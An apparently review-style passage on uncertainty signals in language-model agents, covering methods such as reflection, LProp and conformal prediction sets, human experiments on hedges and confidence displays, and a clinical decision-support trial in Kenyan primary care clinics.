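5. If the best score is still below the threshold, the agent loads its full history in place of the last few steps and tries again.

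The success rate rose from 63.6% for an ordinary agent to 74.3% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated home, and from 29.3% to 42.9% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Some of this gain comes from extra computation, since sampling several lines of reasoning and comparing them alone raised the rates to 69.5% and 37.1%. Memory without reflection, which records past doubts but does not act on them, reached only 65.7% and 31.4%, so most of the additional successes came from acting on the doubts. The record did greatly improve calibration at the final step of the household tasks, with an ECE of 0.11 compared with 0.31 for the ordinary agent.

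Reflection also has a drawback that the success rate does not show. It often raised confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones, partly because successful runs began with high confidence. In hard cases, reflection sometimes led the agent to adopt a wrong plan and store the higher confidence for later steps to rely on. Zhang and colleagues report that their method corrected 14.3% of the ordinary agent's failures and turned 3.6% of its successes into failures. These figures are consistent with the 10.7-point gain only if both are percentages of all tasks, not of failures and successes separately.

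The test also casts doubt on the idea that a run is only as reliable as its least certain step. On the household tasks, confidence at the last step had an AUROC of 0.97, while the lowest confidence in the run had 0.79. But an agent still searching for an object at its fiftieth and last permitted step has good reason to report low confidence, so a high AUROC at that point doesn't show that the agent could have given a warning in time.

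### Passing on the alternatives

An agent that passes on "D, 92% confident" gives the next step no help in choosing another answer if D turns out to be wrong. LProp, the method of Shi and colleagues, passes on a list of candidate answers. Each comes with its share of support and a compressed copy of the hidden states that the model had when it considered that answer. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the hidden states and the support. In its simplest form, the update is:

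*new support for an answer ∝ old support × a factor that depends on the new evidence*

The method then rescales the support so that it sums to 1. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a case they chose afterwards, a statistics question with four options. The first solver gave 91.6% to D and 5.1% to B, the right answer. After a second solver's derivation, B had 76.9% and D 21.7%, and a check of that derivation raised B to 87.3%. The derivation multiplied the odds of B against D by about 63, enough to overcome the first solver's strong preference for D. This correction was possible only because B was still on the list, since the method cannot select a missing answer, whatever the evidence.

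Their main experiment covers four sets of questions and two open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. The researchers turned each question into a series of handoffs. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions with a passage of text, they cut the passage into three blocks. A "source" reads the first block and passes on its candidates. A "receiver" reads the second and third blocks in turn but never sees the first. The same model is used for both roles.

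The table shows the AUROC for telling wrong final answers from right ones.

| Method | BoolQ, Qwen | StrategyQA, Qwen | Mathematics, Qwen | HotpotQA, Qwen | BoolQ, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LProp | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| AUQ | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| SAUP | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| UProp | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| TRACER | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

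The difference matters for decisions. Suppose a user with C = 1 and L = 10 checks the half of the BoolQ answers that each method rates as riskiest. With Qwen, 94.6% of the unchecked answers are right under LProp and 84.9% under AUQ. The average loss per answer is 0.77 with LProp and 1.26 with AUQ, compared with 1 for checking everything.

However, Shi and colleagues designed both the winning method and the test, and they ran the competing methods themselves. Several competitors scored near chance, and the test suits some of them badly. TRACER detects loops and failed coordination in long conversations that involve tool use, and these problems rarely occur when a model reads two blocks of text. The comparison used the plain version of SAUP, which had an AUROC of 0.51 here but at least 0.75 on StrategyQA when its developers tested it with other models. AUQ relies on a model's stated confidence,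 which Zhang and colleagues say works less well in models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, and both models here are close to that size.

The methods also differed in their training. LProp learned from 4,096 BoolQ questions with known answers, and from 512 questions in each of the other sets, while the other methods were trained only if they required it. SAUP, TRACER and UProp cannot revise an answer, so Shi and colleagues gave the agent its uncertainty score and let it reflect once before it answered. The score therefore seems to describe the run before the reflection, although the AUROC evaluates it against the answer given afterwards. The comparison is good evidence that a trained update helps small models on short question-answering tasks, but it provides little evidence of how the five methods would rank in an agent that uses tools for fifty steps.

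Better tests would grade the individual steps as well as the final answer. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that such benchmarks are scarce. Lin and colleagues add that few of the benchmarks they examined assess whether an agent signals doubt about decisions likely to fail.

### From a signal to an action

A risk score has no effect until a rule connects it to an action. In the survey by Xia and colleagues, the office assistant searches again when it finds too few relevant rules. A separate program also checks its draft. Depending on the result, the system either returns the answer with a qualification and a log entry or holds it for a human reviewer.

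Another option is to send the question to a stronger and more expensive model. Shi and colleagues describe systems that decide whether to do this at different stages. HybridLLM predicts a question's difficulty before any model answers. FrugalGPT scores the cheaper model's answer and moves to the next model if the score is below a threshold. Waiting for an answer adds its price but provides more information for the decision.

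The cost-loss rule extends to this choice. Let p be the cheap model's probability of error, S the price of the stronger model and q the stronger model's error rate, with L as before. Routing is better than accepting the first answer when pL is greater than S + qL, or:

*route when p > S/L + q*

With S = 0.2, L = 10 and q = 5%, the threshold is 7%. The expected loss from routing is 0.7, which is also lower than the loss of 1 from a human check that always finds the error. But q must be the stronger model's error rate on the questions that the system routes to it, which are harder than average. If the stronger model gets 30% of those wrong, the expected loss is 3.2 and the human check is better. A router tuned to the model's overall accuracy would still send these questions to the model instead of a person.

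A stronger model cannot supply a detail that the employee left out or a policy that the search missed, so the system also needs rules for when to ask the employee and when to search. FLARE, another system that Shi and colleagues describe, searches when the model is about to write words it assigns a low probability. A single confidence score isn't enough to choose between these actions, because it doesn't show what the uncertainty is about.

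### The robot that asks for help

Ren and colleagues (2023) gave a robot planner a rule for when to ask a person for help. The planner builds a prediction set of possible next actions. The robot carries out the action if the set holds only one, and asks for help if it holds more than one.

Suppose someone asks a robot to bring "the cup" when a red cup and a blue cup are on the table. The planner gives 50% to fetching the red cup, 42% to fetching the blue cup and 8% to opening a drawer. If the cut-off, calibrated on past cases, is 15%, the set of actions above it includes fetching either cup, so the robot asks which one to bring. If the request had been for the red cup, the planner might have given that action 93%, and the robot would have acted without asking.

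This rule turns the coverage guarantee into a success rate. If at least 90% of sets contain a right action and the person always chooses correctly from the set, the robot fails at most 10% of the time. When the set contains a right action, the robot either carries it out or learns it from the person, so it can fail only when the set contains none. A planner with poor probabilities has larger sets, so it has to ask more often.

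The guarantee weakens with each added step. With five steps at 90% coverage each, the guaranteed rate for the whole task is only 50%, because the five 10% failure rates could add up to 50%. Guaranteeing 90% for the whole task this way requires 98% coverage at each step, which makes the sets larger and the questions more frequent. It also requires at least 49 past cases, compared with nine for 90% coverage. An alternative is to set the cut-off from complete past tasks, scoring each by its worst step. One guarantee then covers the whole task, if new tasks resemble the past ones in length and difficulty.

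Counting the actions in the set ignores the stakes. If the person doesn't care which cup arrives, the robot asks for no reason. If a mistake would be disastrous, a remaining 8% may justify a question even when the set holds a single action. The rule of Dong and colleagues, described earlier, takes the stakes into account but has no coverage guarantee. Other later work applies conformal methods to the text a model returns. Shi and colleagues describe two such methods. One builds sets of generated answers that contain an acceptable answer at a chosen rate. The other replaces poorly supported claims with less specific ones until the risk of an unsupported claim is low enough. With the second method, the office assistant could write that a laptop purchase "may need approval" instead of naming the approver.

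### Rich signals and readable ones

Xia and colleagues describe a recurring tension between how detailed a signal is and whether the next component can accept it. Almost any program can compare a number with a threshold, but it can't tell from the number what to check. AUQ's written explanations contain more information, and any language model or person can read them. Even when the agent's memory held only the most recent step, AUQ did 5 points better than the ordinary agent. However, the explanations add text to process. In Shi and colleagues' experiment with Qwen, AUQ used about 4,700 tokens per BoolQ question and LProp about 580, although that count excludes LProp's training and the storage of its hidden states.

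Shi and colleagues also varied what the source passes on while keeping the questions and later evidence the same. The table gives the number of right answers with Qwen3-8B.

| What the source passes on | BoolQ (of 1,000) | StrategyQA (of 480) | Mathematics (of 314) | HotpotQA (of 512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its first answer, with no revision | 709 | 313 | 281 | 245 |
| Probabilities of the candidates | 781 | 320 | 282 | 242 |
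| A text summary of 128 tokens | 825 | 352 | 285 | 254 |
| Probabilities and hidden states | 840 | 361 | 287 | 263 |

Hidden states gave the best result each time, but a short summary in ordinary words achieved most of the gain. On BoolQ the two differed by 15 answers in 1,000, and retraining LProp for this experiment had already changed its total by 9. Probabilities alone were clearly worse than the summary on all sets except mathematics, where the options differed little.

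Hidden states offer their small advantage only when the next component uses the same base model, because another model represents text differently. Changing the model may mean training the update again. Most commercial models can't be used this way because they keep their hidden states private. A reviewer who receives an escalated case can't read hidden states, so a system that relies on them must produce a separate explanation for the reviewer, and someone has to test whether the explanation matches the signal that triggered the escalation.

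## Controlled experiments with people

An explanation attached to an escalated case, or a hedge before an answer, has an effect only if it changes the reader's decision. Researchers test whether it does by giving people a model's answers with and without signs of uncertainty and recording what they do.

### What the experiments measure

In most of these experiments, participants read a question and a model's answer, look things up if they want to, and then give their own answer. The researchers prepare the model's answers in advance so that everyone sees the same ones, and they usually choose questions so that half of these answers are wrong. *Agreement* is the share of questions on which a participant gives the same final answer as the model. Researchers also record checking (opening a source or searching the web), trust (from questionnaires) and the accuracy of the final answers.

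These outcomes can move separately. If a question has only two possible answers, accuracy depends on the share of questions that the model gets right (*a*), how often people follow it when it is right (*R*), and how often they follow it when it is wrong (*W*):

*accuracy = a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W)*

Suppose a warning makes people trust a model less overall, lowering both R and W by 10 points. If the model is right half the time, the gains and losses cancel out and people's accuracy stays the same. If it is right 90% of the time, people lose 9 points on its right answers and gain 1 point on its wrong ones, so their accuracy falls by 8 points. Reducing trust therefore doesn't necessarily improve decisions. A warning that lowers W and leaves R unchanged helps regardless of the model's accuracy.

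### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 crowdworkers in the United States eight yes/no medical questions that most lay people could not answer. The model's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. Two other groups saw half of the answers begin with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). A fourth group never saw the system. Everyone could search the web.

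The table gives averages that the researchers estimated with statistical models, so the rows don't add up exactly.

| Outcome | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Right final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right final answers where the system was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
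| Right final answers where the system was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |

First-person hedges lowered people's agreement with the system and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw first-person hedges followed 52% of the system's wrong answers, compared with 67% without hedges, and followed its right answers about as often.

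The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about which answers were wrong. The gain must have come from participants taking extra care. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged answers.

Some of this care seems to have carried over to answers without a hedge. When the system was wrong and did not hedge, the first-person group gave the right answer 44% of the time, compared with 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that never saw a hedge. "I'm not sure" may therefore have lowered people's opinion of the whole system, while "It's not clear" may have affected only the answer it introduced. People's wish to use the system also fell only in the first-person group, which fits this interpretation.

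Participants' explanations of the hedges also varied with the wording. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the uncertainty to limitations of the system, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often attributed it to a hard question or conflicting information (52% compared with 41%). This difference roughly matches the distinction between missing knowledge and chance, although conflicting sources can also be a sign of missing knowledge. A small change of wording can thus influence whether readers attribute uncertainty to the model or to the question, even when the model hasn't measured either source of uncertainty.

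The group without the system was the most accurate and the fastest. This reflects how often the system was wrong. Seeing its answers raised accuracy by about 11 points when it was right and lowered it by about 32 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a better system, it would improve their accuracy only if it were right more than 75% of the time. With first-person hedges, that threshold falls to 58%.

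### When a hedge is worth including

Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group.

| Share of right final answers | No hedge on this answer | Hedge on this answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, system right | 92.9% | 89.2% | −3.7 |
| First-person group, system wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% | +8.4 |
| Impersonal group, system right | 94.8% | 83.1% | −11.7 |
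| Impersonal group, system wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% | +15.2 |

These figures give a threshold for hedging, much as the cost-loss rule gives one for checking. A first-person hedge raises accuracy by 8.4 points when the answer is wrong and lowers it by 3.7 when the answer is right. If p is the probability that the answer is wrong, the hedge raises expected accuracy only when 8.4p > 3.7(1 − p), or when p is above about 31%. For an impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 44%.

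If the office assistant puts "It's not clear, but" before an answer that has a 10% chance of being wrong, the employee's expected accuracy falls by 9 points on these figures, because the answer is usually right and the hedge raises doubts about it. The estimates are imprecise and leave out any extra care the hedge prompts with other answers, so the exact thresholds are unreliable. Still, the calculation shows how a product that hedges every answer to be safe could leave its users worse off.

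Research on persuasion finds that people engage more with first-person messages. Kim and colleagues warn that first-person phrasing could therefore also do harm, by making an unjustified "I'm certain" more convincing.

### One number, marked steps or marked words

A hedge or a percentage covers a whole answer, although the doubt may concern a single claim in it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it helps people to see where the doubt lies. They took medical questions from the same collection as Kim and colleagues and generated answers with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Four of the eight answers were wrong. The 192 participants were regular internet workers who had used language models before, and nearly all had a degree, but none worked in medicine. One group of 48 saw the plain answers. Each of the others saw the same answers with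 one of three displays:

- a bar with a single percentage, which the model stated for its whole answer;
- a diagram that linked the central claim to the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each;
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

Shaded words raised agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%. The diagram did not change agreement, but it made participants check less. They clicked on a link for 32% of the questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. The single percentage and the diagram both made people less confident in their own answers. Accuracy ranged from 61.7% with the single percentage to 65.7% with no display, and none of the differences was significant.

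This experiment and the one by Kim and colleagues both used yes/no questions, so the accuracy formula applies to both. The table shows, in percentage points, how each display changed people's behaviour compared with the group in the same study that saw no uncertainty. The last two columns are calculated, and the final one assumes that people would react the same way to a model that is right 90% of the time.

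| Study | Display | Following right answers | Following wrong answers | Accuracy if the model is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | First-person hedges | +2 | −15 | +8 | +3 |
| Kim and colleagues | Impersonal hedges | 0 | −7 | +4 | +1 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | One percentage | −6 | +3 | −5 | −6 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Percentage for each step | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
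| Villavicencio and colleagues | Shaded words | +6 | +6 | 0 | +5 |

Chance could explain many of these differences. Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant evidence that any display changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Shading words made people follow right and wrong answers more often by about the same amount. This shift makes no difference to accuracy if the model is wrong half the time, and it would help users of a model that is usually right, so agreement is a poor measure of harm.

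Even so, red shading meant as a warning seems to have reassured people. Villavicencio and colleagues call this effect "local reassurance" and say it makes people more willing to accept the answer. Perhaps people assumed the unmarked words were safe. That would be a mistake, because a model that has learned an outdated drug dose may give it a high probability, leaving it unshaded. Some participants said the shading guided their attention to what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise".

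Highlighting may work better when it marks what people are likely to edit. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which programmers finished their tasks faster with code highlighted this way. It also describes an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced reliance on wrong answers but made people reject more right ones.

### Is less checking worse?

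Villavicencio and colleagues treat the drop in checking among people who saw the diagram as a risk, because the display may have replaced independent sources. Their figures also allow a more favourable reading. People who saw the diagram searched the web for about 16% of the questions the model got right and 34% of those it got wrong. People with no display searched for 34% of all questions, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. The diagram group therefore seem to have skipped searches mainly on questions the model got right. They reached about the same accuracy with fewer searches, which is an improvement if checking takes time or effort.

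Searching helped little in either group. Even with web access, people accepted about half of the wrong answers. One participant who reported searching carefully and feeling highly confident got half of the questions right. The cost-loss rule's assumption that a check always finds the error did not hold here. People may therefore need help understanding what they find, as well as a prompt to check.

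The experiment does not isolate the effect of the level of detail, because the displays also differed in appearance and drew on different signals. The researchers defend this as realistic, since each level of detail calls for its own method. The findings on trust are also uncertain. In the main analysis, people who saw the diagram had slightly less confidence in the model than those who saw no display, but the difference was not significant. In a later exploratory analysis, the same group had the most confidence in the model.

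### Explaining why the model is unsure

A certainty percentage does not show people what to check, so a system could explain the reasons for its uncertainty. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested such explanations with 208 crowdworkers who judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, labeled each claim true or false. Everyone saw this verdict, a certainty percentage and buttons that opened the two documents used for the verdict. One group saw only these, a second also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third instead read an explanation of the certainty, which pointed to passages that agreed or conflicted.

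Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research. This is the same choice as in the cost-loss rule, although the research was imaginary.

| What participants saw | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| With an explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| With an explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

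Chance could explain the differences between the groups in their use of verdicts. If doing more research counts as a loss of 1 and using a wrong verdict as a loss of 10, the three groups' average losses per claim would be 2.2, 2.4 and 2.1. Doing more research on every claim would bring the average loss to 1. None of the groups was nearly cautious enough, given those losses and a model that is wrong half the time.

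The percentage influenced participants, who used 63% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 47% of the others. But the researchers had chosen the claims so that right and wrong verdicts were equally common at high and low certainty, so following the percentage could not have improved anyone's decisions. Participants told right verdicts from wrong ones mainly by reading the documents. They named the documents as a basis for 68% of their decisions and the percentage for 31%, and only three of the 208 never opened a document.

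Easy access probably contributed to this, since the documents opened inside the task window, next to the verdict. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where sources were links to other websites, participants clicked a link for about a third of the answers. However, the fact-checking task was also about evidence, and the researchers had told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable.

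One of the claims shows why an explanation of certainty can confuse people. According to the claim, a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating the energy that went into building it. The model correctly judged this false, with a certainty of 31%. The explanation first cites a headline saying that a professor did *not* make this claim, as evidence against the claim. It then cites some words from the same headline that match the claim, as a reason for doubt. A reader who understands the headline can see that only the first point makes sense.

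The certainty figure is also easy to misread. The researchers calculated it from the entropy of the model's output, so it was not the probability that the verdict was right. Someone who learns that a verdict of "false" is 31% certain may conclude that the claim is probably true, even though a model that picks the more probable of two verdicts gives its choice a probability of at least 50%. This is an example of the semantic drift that Xia and colleagues describe.

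Participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful (3.8 and 3.9 out of 5) than the bare restatement of verdict and certainty (3.3). In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, Sun (2026) distinguishes three qualities that explain this gap between ratings and decisions. An explanation can be plausible to its readers, useful for what they want to do, and faithful to how the model reached its output. Ratings mostly measure plausibility, and decisions measure usefulness. An experiment with people cannot establish faithfulness, because participants cannot see the model's computation. The researchers also edited some explanations by hand to fit the intended format, and an automatic system could not rely on such editing.

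### What people take "confidence" to mean

Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some thought the number was the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One said that a very confident chatbot must have double-checked its answer, so she would not need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

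Each of these meanings calls for a different action. If 85% is the probability that the answer is right, a user with C = 1 and L = 10 should check it, because the 15% chance of error is above the 10% threshold. If 85% of the text is accurate, the user should look for the part that is wrong. If the chatbot has already checked the answer, the user does not need to do anything more.

The researchers then showed 5,151 adults in the United States a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the versions were wrong, some of them badly. One gave the drug's maximum dose as 7,400 mg a day, about three times the figure in the right version. Some screenshots had no indicator. Others showed the chatbot's confidence as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage or a sentence, and some showed sources.

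Participants rated the accuracy of the answer from 1 to 5. Answers labeled high confidence averaged 3.77 and those labeled low confidence averaged 3.62. The difference was statistically significant, but the label accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Participants also rated right answers only slightly higher than wrong ones, at 3.78 against 3.63.

Next, participants learned whether the chatbot had been right. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the chatbot had been right and fell by 1.42 if it had been wrong. The type of indicator no longer significantly affected trust. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and 0.41 after low-confidence ones.

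From this, Warren, Eser and colleagues suggest that it may be better for confidence indicators to err on the side of caution. Such indicators might protect trust in a chatbot after an error, but the experiment does not show that they would protect its users. Nobody in it had to decide anything, and the comparison of hedged and unhedged answers above suggests that needless doubt also leads people into mistakes. (Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which has a chatbot of its own.)

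The same project surveyed 1,000 people who use chatbots at least once a month. They most often verified an answer by looking it up online or reading the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom, although 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health or medical advice.

### Spending a limited number of checks

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool to help employees choose which statements to check when they have time for only a few. They tested it on 18 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26. Each participant prepared two long texts, written by Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, for an imagined teammate. Participants could check only five statements in each text, for example by opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model.

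For one text, participants saw a label next to each sentence rating its support as low, medium or high. For the other, U-Lens showed a list of doubtful passages in order of priority, with an explanation of the concern and a recommended next step for each. Both versions used the same statistical estimate of whether a statement was supported, but U-Lens also marked single words, longer passages and apparent contradictions.

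| Outcome | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on statements without errors (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Minutes for the whole task | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Correct judgements about the checked statements | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All of these differences except the one in judgements were significant. Presenting similar information as a ranked list of things to do, rather than as a label on every sentence, made people's checks much more efficient. It also improved the next handoff, because people's notes described more clearly what they had checked and what remained uncertain.

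With U-Lens, about 97% of the checks went to statements that contained errors, but people judged only 72.5% of the checked statements correctly. They apparently read many errors without recognising them, as also happened in the medical experiment of Villavicencio and colleagues. The study is small, and its authors designed the tool. Everyone in it also had some uncertainty display, so it cannot show whether the sentence labels were better than no display.

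Prediction sets also direct attention, by narrowing the possible answers to a short list. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets, which grow when the model is less certain, than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. Because both groups received sets, the trial does not settle the dispute described earlier about whether a set or a calibrated probability is the better guide.

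### Weak signals, frequent errors and low stakes

The main experiments on reliance tested signals that were unlikely to help. Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, and Warren, Shklovski and colleagues balanced certainty against correctness. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select their signals for accuracy because they wanted to reflect what current models provide. These designs are good for studying how people react to a sign of doubt, but they understate what a good signal could achieve, because a hedge that appeared mainly on wrong answers would cause less needless doubt about right ones.

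Some evidence suggests that people respond better when confidence signals are more accurate. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Radensky and colleagues in which accurate confidence signals from a conversational music recommender increased trust the most and did not encourage people to follow bad recommendations. The training method of Band and colleagues, covered in the section on theory, also led human readers to make better-calibrated forecasts.

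An error rate of 50% is also artificial. It hides the harm done by general distrust, as the formula for accuracy shows, and it may make people more suspicious than they would be at work. An employee using a model that is wrong once in fifty answers may stop looking for errors, and experiments with eight questions cannot capture this. Participants also don't usually learn during the session which answers were wrong, so they cannot discover whether hedged answers are less reliable. In the screenshot experiment, people reacted strongly to a single revealed error, which suggests that over months of use a chatbot's record could shape trust much more than its labels do.

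The models in these experiments were weaker than those people use in 2026, and the participants may have differed from today's users. When answers contained no hedges, people followed 67% of the wrong ones in Kim and colleagues' experiment, run in September 2023, and 52% in the later experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. Participants in the later experiment often said they already knew that language models make mistakes. However, they were also better educated and saw different answers, so the two figures do not establish a trend.

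Lay people answering questions for a fixed payment also have less to lose than a doctor or a procurement officer. Professionals may recognise errors that lay people miss, and they often know things about a case that the model does not. They may also have less time for each answer and more reason to avoid blame. These differences could make a hedge more or less useful to them, so an organisation can't assume either.

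It could instead run a trial with its own staff, showing the uncertainty signal on a random half of the answers and comparing R and W between the halves. But detecting a fall in W from 50% to 40% with 80% power would require about 385 wrong answers in each half, even if all the decisions were independent. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, each half would need about 3,850 answers, and someone would have to mark every one as right or wrong. Planting known errors would reduce the number of answers needed, but it would also bring back the artificially high error rate of the laboratory.

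## Observations of deployed products and reports of failures

Audits of chatbots, the records of organisations that use them, and official accounts of failures show what real products display and what people do with it at work. Experiments can't show this, but they can compare people who see a sign of doubt with people who don't.

### Medical disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted how often models' answers contain a medical disclaimer. They submitted each of 500 health questions based on common internet searches and 1,500 images (mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs) three times to models from several companies. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it stated explicitly that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice, so a suggestion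 to see a doctor did not count.

For the health questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none. The downward trend is clear, but the yearly averages depend heavily on individual models. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and most of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which added disclaimers to 57.2% of its answers. For images, the researchers report a fall from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the 1.05% is inconsistent with their detailed results. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, which puts the average of the four 2025 models at about 10%.

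The researchers ran all the tests in early 2025 through an API, so they compared generations of models, not what the public saw each year. The audit would also have missed any notice that a chatbot's app displays around the answers.

Even if a chatbot attached a disclaimer to every answer, such as a statement that it is not a doctor, the disclaimer wouldn't indicate how uncertain any particular answer is, because it would be equally true whether the answer was right or wrong. It might make people more careful in general, but it couldn't show them which answers to check.

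Sharma and colleagues found that models added disclaimers more often to high-risk images, such as mammograms that strongly suggested cancer. But these images are not necessarily harder to interpret, since a large tumour may be easy to recognise. More accurate models also used fewer disclaimers, but the study did not test whether an individual model added them more often to its wrong answers, which is what a user would need to know.

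### Coloured alerts in Kenyan clinics

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to look for mistakes in patients' records at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Whenever a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis, the model reads the record and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician may ignore, and red as a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

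The colours mark how serious a concern is, not how confident the model is. Penda's instructions to the model included examples for each colour, such as missing vital signs for red. The model can be certain that a temperature is missing and quite unsure whether a drug is unsuitable, and both alerts will be red. Korom and colleagues blur this distinction when they describe red alerts as cases with a high "probability or severity" of harm, which are separate quantities, p and L, in the cost-loss rule. A clinician can use a red alert to decide what to look at first, but not how far to trust the alert over their own judgement.

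The colours still carried some information about errors. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how often they found a clinically meaningful error, grouped by the last colour the model gave.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
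| Choice of tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours distinguished better treatments from worse ones, but a third of the treatments marked green contained an error. They did not indicate which choices of tests were better. The absolute error rates are uncertain because two physicians who reviewed the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (their agreement was about 0.2 to 0.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

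### Did the alerts change decisions?

Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from January to April 2025. The comparison covers 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 18,990 visits to 49 clinicians without it. For the second group, the model ran in the background and recorded alerts that nobody saw.

In the main period, from March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Errors fell from roughly 35% to 29% of diagnoses and from 57% to 49% of treatments.

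In the first month, the reductions in both kinds of error had been small enough to be due to chance, and 35–40% of visits in both groups had ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians, and told each of them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The study does not show how much each change contributed, but displaying the alerts was clearly not enough.

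One death shows why an organisation needs to record whether clinicians acknowledge alerts, as well as the alerts themselves. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after a visit in which the model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red alerts did not appear reliably at that time, and Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements, so the investigators could not tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts.

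OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded a later trial, though OpenAI provided computing credits and technical advice. That trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomised 103 Penda clinicians and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

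Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported this result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The article kept the journal's warning about significance, but readers could not tell from it that the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. One of the researchers told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

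The trial also examined how clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions on whether to follow it justified in only 28.4% of cases. Most of the missed benefit therefore came from clinicians not fully following good advice.

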